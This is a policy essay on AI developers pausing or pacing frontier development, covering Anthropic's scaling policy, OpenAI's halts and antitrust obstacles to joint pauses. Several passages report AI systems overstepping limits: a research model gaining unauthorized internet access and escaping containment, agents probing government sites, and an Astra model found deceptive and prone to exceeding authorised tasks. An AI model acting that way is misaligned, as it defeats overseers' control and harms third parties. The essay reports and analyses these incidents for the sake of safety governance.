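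Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Amodei writes that his company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The 2022 delay is probably the clearest example, and it postponed the race by a few months at most.

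### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that under the 2023 policy Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

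The commitment was never absolute. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 still required the company to pause a training run if the new model became too capable for the security measures in place. But it added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

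People have since argued about whether the early promise required Anthropic to pause alone. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that an early description of such commitments did not mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where other developers had not paused. That seems right as a reading of the words, though anyone who relied on them was also relying on Anthropic to interpret them.

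On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the scheme with version 3.0, which made the obligation to pause depend on competitors. According to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, another LessWrong post, the appendix "Commitments Related to Competitors" applies when Anthropic has a lead. The company must then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up the lead. On that reading, Anthropic has no obligation to stop if it is level with its rivals.

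Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the dangerous thresholds, governments had become less willing to regulate, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead.

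Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. It described the April wording changes as minor. A later revision gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, keeps the appendix on competitors.

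The 2023 promise was useful because it did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic gave that up for a rule it is more likely to keep. A company that has promised to stop regardless of what its rivals do will look for reasons to judge its safeguards adequate, and the old policy left that judgment largely to Anthropic. The new policy has a similar weakness, since Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead.

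### OpenAI's halts in July and September 2026

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. It immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more restricted way to run code and went through the affected jobs one at a time. In late July it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

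Smaller training runs and tests continued, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Another reason for caution had emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Many Astra jobs then had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

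No one ordered OpenAI to slow the release of its Astra model. It told the US government of its plans voluntarily, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. The only figure it published was for monitoring, which used extra compute equal to about 20 per cent of the compute being monitored.

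The new protections soon proved inadequate. On 20 September an internal research model gained unauthorized internet access during testing. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, said that the company had stopped all use of its most capable models, not only their training (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). The halt did not cover less capable models. OpenAI also gave up on training the model involved and planned to start a new run with better alignment.

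During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. That was 11 days after the incident and six days after OpenAI announced the pause. The public had no way of knowing that the pause was over until OpenAI disclosed the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

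*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's later statement that the September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The company expects to pause again as new problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). On 28 September it published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which say that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI applies that rule strictly, it will have a reason to stop before something goes wrong. But it still described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as something to work towards.

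### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

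OpenAI gave up the sales the model would have brought in, though it has not said how much they were worth. It continued developing other models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), no more than two months after its predecessor's planned release date. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. That is believable, but a customer who looked only at the version numbers would hardly have noticed a delay.

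OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is still better evidence of restraint than its short duration suggests. The model had failed internal tests that nobody outside the company would have known about, and OpenAI could have released it with a few reassuring words. But companies often drop products that work poorly, and a model that keeps exceeding its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for holding it back.

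### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision. Both of OpenAI's halts, by contrast, were responses to a particular incident or concern.

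Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to projects such as alignment. This move may matter more than the date, because a company that postpones a run but leaves the same people improving the methods for it could start in January with a better plan and make up much of the lost time. CNN's account, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas the other reports describe only the delay to training.

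Amodei called the delay a significant concession, but investors did not seem to mind. The shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, to $106.45, which added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, going by its first-day valuation. By contrast, the LessWrong post on Anthropic's policy described a hypothetical future pause in which the company lost perhaps $2 billion of value a day and its managers looked for the cheapest fix that would let them continue. One day's trading in a volatile new stock proves little, and investors may have been reacting to other news, but the rise weakens the claim that shareholders will always punish a chief executive who announces a delay. A six-week delay may be too short to worry them.

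As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make later models more capable (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone.

The rule probably slows Anthropic very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14-day wait. If a new model makes them 10 per cent faster, the work they do in 14 days with the old model would have taken 12.7 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses 1.3 days of research per wait. If the new model doubles their speed, it loses seven days. The limit therefore tightens as AI takes over more of the research, which is sensible. At its present length, the wait is mainly useful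 as practice, because Anthropic has to work out what counts as a frontier model and as capability research.

### Did anyone follow?

There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would do the same. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the day of Anthropic's announcement, but in it they proposed shared limits. Lotz, who covered both essays, mentions no matching delay at OpenAI. The reports by Ortutay and Reuters don't mention any halt at Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or DeepSeek either. By 5 December, only five days had passed since Anthropic's announcement, too few to judge its effect, but rivals had had more than two months to copy OpenAI's September halt.

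Google declined to release its image generator Imagen in 2022, and Meta withheld its speech generator Voicebox in 2023, both citing the risk of misuse. Both companies continued their research in those fields. A late release doesn't show that a company chose to be cautious, though, because delays can also have technical causes. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The Financial Times reported that year that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company could not train it successfully on Huawei chips.

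### How much time can a lone pause buy?

Suppose that the leading company would reach some new capability today and its nearest rival would reach it L days later. The leader then stops for P days, while the rival carries on at the same speed. The world first sees the capability after P days, when the leader gets there, or after L days, when the rival does, whichever comes sooner. The delay to the frontier is therefore at most

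min(P, L),

the shorter of the pause and the lead. If the company that pauses is not in front, its lead is zero and so is the delay.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Delay from an 11-day halt | Delay from a six-week postponement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 0 days |
| One week | 7 days | 7 days |
| One month | 11 days | 30 days |
| Three months | 11 days | 42 days |

Ortutay reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that they lead Chinese developers by no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If OpenAI led by at least two weeks in September, its halt could have delayed the frontier by up to 11 days, but if Anthropic led, the halt caused no delay. Anthropic's postponement could delay the frontier by the full six weeks, but only if no other developer is within six weeks of the company.

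The true figures are probably much lower than these upper limits, because neither company stopped all its work. Lifland's estimate of two or three days for a six-week postponement is about a fifteenth of the maximum. Even if his estimate were five times too low, the delay would be about two weeks. OpenAI's September halt was shorter but covered more kinds of work, so each day of it may have caused more delay.

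Pausing also uses up a company's lead. A company that is 60 days ahead and stops completely for 11 days, then for six weeks, has seven days left. To avoid falling behind, it can't pause for longer in total than its initial lead plus whatever it gains between pauses. Anthropic's appendix on competitors includes the same limit, since the obligation to delay ends when the company loses its lead.

All of this assumes that the rival's speed does not change. A follower that sees a chance to overtake may invest more and close the gap sooner, as the model by Roussel and colleagues would predict. But followers also copy the leader's methods and train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). If the leader has nothing new to copy, followers may slow down too, and the delay could then be longer than the original lead. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

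A lone pause can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow progress at the frontier. If the main danger is that a company loses control of its own agents, that company can reduce the danger without help from others. OpenAI's most capable models, for example, could not attack anyone while they were switched off. Slowing the frontier matters for dangers that any developer could create, because stopping one developer only changes who creates them first.

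### Restraint, or repairs after a failure?

The hopeful reading of 2026 is that companies have now done what many people said they never would. OpenAI stopped training its best models while Anthropic was competing with it for customers, abandoned a model in the middle of training and shelved another that was nearly ready. Anthropic delayed a run 11 days after the largest public offering on record, though no accident had forced it to. No law required any of these decisions, and both companies survived them. These cases count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a frontier developer to stop, even briefly.

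The halts can also be read as ordinary repairs rather than a decision to slow down. OpenAI stopped both times after its agents had escaped their test environments, and resumed once it thought it had fixed the fault. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since it was informing more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another large attack could have brought lawsuits and regulation. OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume, and Kahn concluded from the September escape that the August improvements had not been enough.

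The overall pace did not obviously fall either. The evaluation group METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated in early November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. If progress has doubled in speed, the six weeks that Anthropic is giving up would have brought as much progress as 12 weeks did in 2025, which Amodei can fairly call substantial. But a company that developed at the new speed for 46 weeks of the year and paused for the other six would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as it did the year before.

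OpenAI's two halts are better explained as repairs. That explanation does not fit Anthropic's delay, which no incident prompted, or the decision on GPT-6.1, which was made before any release could cause harm. Those two cases suggest that some companies will accept a small loss for safety without being forced to. None of the cases shows a company permanently giving up its position, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has claimed that it would. A better test will come if Anthropic is dissatisfied in January and a rival is about to overtake it.

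### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Some employees doubt that short pauses are enough. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and these internal models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

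Axios does not say how many employees hold this view, so "many" could mean a large minority or a few dozen outspoken people. But they know the models better than any outside critic, and their employers did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

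Anthropic's reply points to the main objection, which is that research continues at nearly full speed because the company's own staff can still use the withheld model. The danger of losing control also continues, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Meanwhile, the public sees only older models and may think progress has slowed. Anthropic's rule does apply to internal research, but only for 14 days.

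Withholding a model slows research a little in the long run, because the company earns no money from it to spend on the next data centre. It also protects the public from criminals who would misuse the model, which is what matters most for some dangers. But rivals cannot distil a model they cannot access, so the company's lead may grow. It could then use that lead to pause for longer or to get further ahead.

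## Can competing companies agree on a limit?

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead, which may be only a few weeks. If all the leading developers paused together, the delay could last as long as they kept their agreement. By early December 2026, the heads of the largest American developers had said publicly that AI should advance more slowly, and their companies had promised to let outsiders check their safety work. They had not agreed on how much to slow down, or on a level of capability that none of them would exceed.

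### What rivals agreed in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed his call within nine hours, according to Axios in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman's response contained the firmest promise. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them, as Anthropic had promised to, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

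Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", but nobody put a number on those limits. Some cooperation had begun before the essay appeared. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed three days after the essay came out that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

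On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge about a page long. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

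1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls are working and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
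4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

None of the four commitments limits the pace of development, so a company could meet them all while training larger models faster than ever. A critical audit report might lead a board to hold a model back, but the company has not promised to stop work until it has fixed the fault. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to negotiate a limit if they wanted one.

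The Accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The signatories could agree on it partly because it left open what came next. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility for safety.

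### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

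Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They reason as if the companies were in a stag hunt, in which each is willing to hold back but wants assurance that the others will too.

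The proposal leaves out the details needed to make it a limit. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. It also set no timetable. Altman and Brockman said only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company could sincerely support the proposal while expecting the first threshold to be far above anything it plans to build in 2027.

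They also wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI already held this view in 2023, when its leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems. The leaders admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and three and a half years later they still had not proposed one.

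Under the Accord, companies have auditors and board committees but no limit for them to enforce. An obvious next step would be to have them enforce the limit outlined in OpenAI's plan, which has no enforcer, though the companies' lawyers would probably object.

### Why American law discourages such agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A court first looks for an agreement. A company that pauses on its own has not made one, so a halt like OpenAI's in September raises little concern, even if rivals later copy it. Companies that exchange promises have made an agreement, even if they didn't write it down.

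Judges assess most agreements between competitors by comparing the benefits to competition with the harm, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds automatically, or *per se*, without considering any justification. They treat price-fixing, the best-known kind, and agreements to restrict output this way because customers almost always end up paying more or getting less. For example, bakers who agree to bake fewer loaves cannot defend the agreement by arguing that people eat too much bread.

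A joint pause looks a lot like the bakers' agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing competing products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

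#### The carmakers' pact on pollution controls

The US government has treated an agreement to slow research as an antitrust violation before. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four big American carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce air pollution from cars. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, with shared patents and technical results. According to the government, they had also agreed to install new devices only on dates that suited all of them, so no company could win customers or impress regulators by being first.

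The carmakers settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. Their settlement, a court-enforceable consent decree, barred them from jointly delaying such research and from exchanging confidential technical information about it.

*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* ended in a settlement, which does not bind later courts, but the case should still worry anyone drafting an agreement to slow AI development. AI companies could reply that the carmakers held back equipment that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back the source of the danger. That difference matters morally, but it is less clear that it matters legally.

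#### Can safety justify restricting competition?

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethics rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so judges could not make an exception whenever an industry argued that competition made its products unsafe. It added that exempting dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

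Even a court that used the rule of reason might therefore refuse to count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit. Felstead sees some chance that a court would be more receptive, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. But to find out, a company's lawyers would have to recommend years of litigation.

Industries set safety standards together, and courts usually accept them under the rule of reason when the standards rest on expert judgement and a fair procedure, but object when one group rigs the procedure. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards body's meeting with new members to vote down a rival's plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from an antitrust suit.

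A standard also leaves each company free to meet it as fast as it can. A rule that no model may be released until it passes a certain test is much easier to defend than an agreement not to start any training runs before January. OpenAI's thresholds resemble a standard, so they may be easier to defend than a joint pause. However, agreed thresholds that nobody could meet for two years would restrict output as much as a pause would.

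#### The features that make a pact work also make it risky

Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has fallen below an agreed level.

The antitrust risk is low if each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause, and high if all the companies sign an agreement to pause. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

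In a stag hunt, where each company would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, the leader wants proof that its rivals will. A good agreement therefore needs clear commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating. In an antitrust case, each of these would be evidence that the companies had jointly restrained trade. The penalties might not work, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company that broke the agreement could argue that it had been void from the start.

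### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. According to Stan, they want a jury trial, an order to stop the alleged conduct, and damages of three times the loss they can prove.

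The plaintiffs built their case from executives' public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and say Amodei's essay was the offer and the other leaders' replies were the acceptance.

Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated or at least enabled such talks, and that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs cite both remarks, arguing that asking for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating and that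 going ahead without one proves intent.

If Altman meant work that each company can do alone or that does not affect output, his position is stronger than the plaintiffs suggest. OpenAI can admit evaluators or publish a safety method without Google's consent. His position is weaker for an agreement on pace, where each company's promise depends on the others'.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs in such cases must point to facts that suggest an actual agreement, since companies often act alike independently. Several executives praised the same essay on the same day, which does not clearly show an agreement, although Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs' case. The plaintiffs must also show a loss, which will be hard if progress was speeding up, as METR's November estimate suggests.

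The press had reported no ruling in the case by early December. The lawsuit may already have had an effect, since Anthropic acted alone in its main steps after September, and Amodei addressed his next proposals to lawmakers. But Amodei had announced a unilateral step before anyone sued, and OpenAI was still calling for an agreement among companies ten weeks after the suit.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Since the 1960s, the Supreme Court has protected competitors' right to lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. It is therefore legally safer for the companies to ask the government to limit all of them than to agree to limit themselves.

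### Would a waiver or official guidance help?

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from working together on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. The government could reduce that fear in several ways, which differ mainly in who could still sue the companies.

| Action | What it would do | Who could still sue |
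|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | An agency tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan | States, customers and rivals |
| New guidelines | The agencies explain when they would weigh the benefits of a joint pause | States, customers and rivals |
| Exemption | Congress protects certain talks or agreements | Depends on the wording |
| Legal requirement | Congress orders companies to stop or slow down at a set point | Almost nobody, since companies would be obeying the law |

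The executive branch can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop chatbot subscribers from suing. If Amodei's "narrow waiver" came from the Justice Department alone, companies would still be exposed to more suits like *Buist*. The waiver would probably still encourage talks, because judges pay some attention to the agencies' views and companies would have less reason to fear criminal cases, which the Justice Department can bring.

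Congress has protected some kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. An earlier article by Felstead in Lawfare suggests copying the exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption of that kind for AI companies, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Their proposal would help a company warn its rivals about an attack but would not cover an agreement on the pace of development. Another statute requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, but it does not cover agreements to refrain from research.

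The Defense Production Act might let companies agree on a limit without a new law. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. But the act is mainly meant to increase supply, so lawyers would have to stretch it to cover an agreement to produce less. Companies that sell AI in Europe must also obey European law, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observes that they have nobody there to ask for a similar waiver.

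#### What antitrust experts think

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published experts' answers to a question about rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One thought business review letters suited the problem well but lacked confidence in today's agencies. Another said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition.

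One expert objected to the idea that existing law can handle the problem by balancing safety against competition. The expert wrote that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids that balancing, and that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse, they might later have to accept any other social goal. This expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily as the technology changes. Another expert wanted neither and argued for regulation in advance, saying that the major developers had shown they would not act safely by themselves.

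The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the answers are informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession. They are more encouraging about testing and shared standards than about a pause. Saying that current law allows "legitimate cooperation" does not imply that it allows five companies to agree to stop training.

### Does a slowdown serve the companies that propose it?

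Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to drug companies designing an approval process for generic medicines that is so expensive that none reach the market. The op-ed objects to Amodei's wish to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, which could hurt smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse".

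Whether a limit favors the leading companies depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another. If neither may exceed the leader's current capability, the follower catches up in four months. If both must instead wait 60 days before using each new model for research, the leader will probably stay ahead. Anthropic or Google could easily afford a $10 million audit, but the same bill could put a start-up out of business. Leaders therefore gain most from expensive procedures and least from a ceiling on capability.

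If Karpf is right that Anthropic was ahead, Anthropic and OpenAI have each stressed a limit that would suit their own position. Anthropic wants waiting periods, which keep the leader ahead, while OpenAI wants thresholds, which let others catch up once the leader has stopped. This may be a coincidence, since Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has also praised thresholds.

Industries that capture their regulators usually want a weak national law that overrides stronger local ones and shields them from lawsuits. Anthropic has taken positions that a company seeking capture would be unlikely to choose. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law whose heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei also wants federal AI law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes shielding companies from liability for harm just because they complied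 with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate.

The companies' motives matter less than critics suggest. An agreement that hurt everyone who signed it would soon collapse, so a lasting limit will have to benefit the leading companies in some way. The public should worry about terms that benefit these companies without reducing the danger, and can find such terms by reading the rules.

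#### Who should decide?

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation, even with good intentions. He thinks all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines.

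Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the chatbot subscribers, makes a similar complaint more strongly. He told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between self-serving companies control its safety. He and Karpf both fear the technology and object to the companies choosing the limit among themselves.

Amodei replies that he also asked for government action. In September he called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he outlined a law. He and Karpf now disagree mostly about who should write it. Companies know far more about their models than legislators do, so legislators will have to consult them, but Congress can also get advice from people with no financial stake in the companies.

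### What a law could add

A law could penalise racing. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, racing was always worth 1 more to a company than restraint, so with any fine above 1 each company would do better to hold back whatever the other did. If regulators catch only a share *d* of violations, the fine *f* has to satisfy

*d* × *f* > 1.

If they catch a quarter of violations, the fine must therefore be above 4. A law would also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement. It would remove most of the antitrust problem too, because, as Felstead notes, companies that comply with a binding legal duty are not conspiring.

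#### Amodei's speed limits

In the November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the 60- to 90-day wait, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car rather than just slow down. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 12 weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei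 wants.

But research would continue during each wait, and Lifland expects the longer waits to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. If Lifland is right, Amodei's speed limit alone would not give safety researchers the time he thinks they need, and most of the slowdown would have to come from his fifth element, pacing the frontier.

That element is also the hardest to put into a bill. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to do it. He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress frightens enough people, and fears they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

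#### The bills before Congress

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
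- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Schiff's bill would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

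Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

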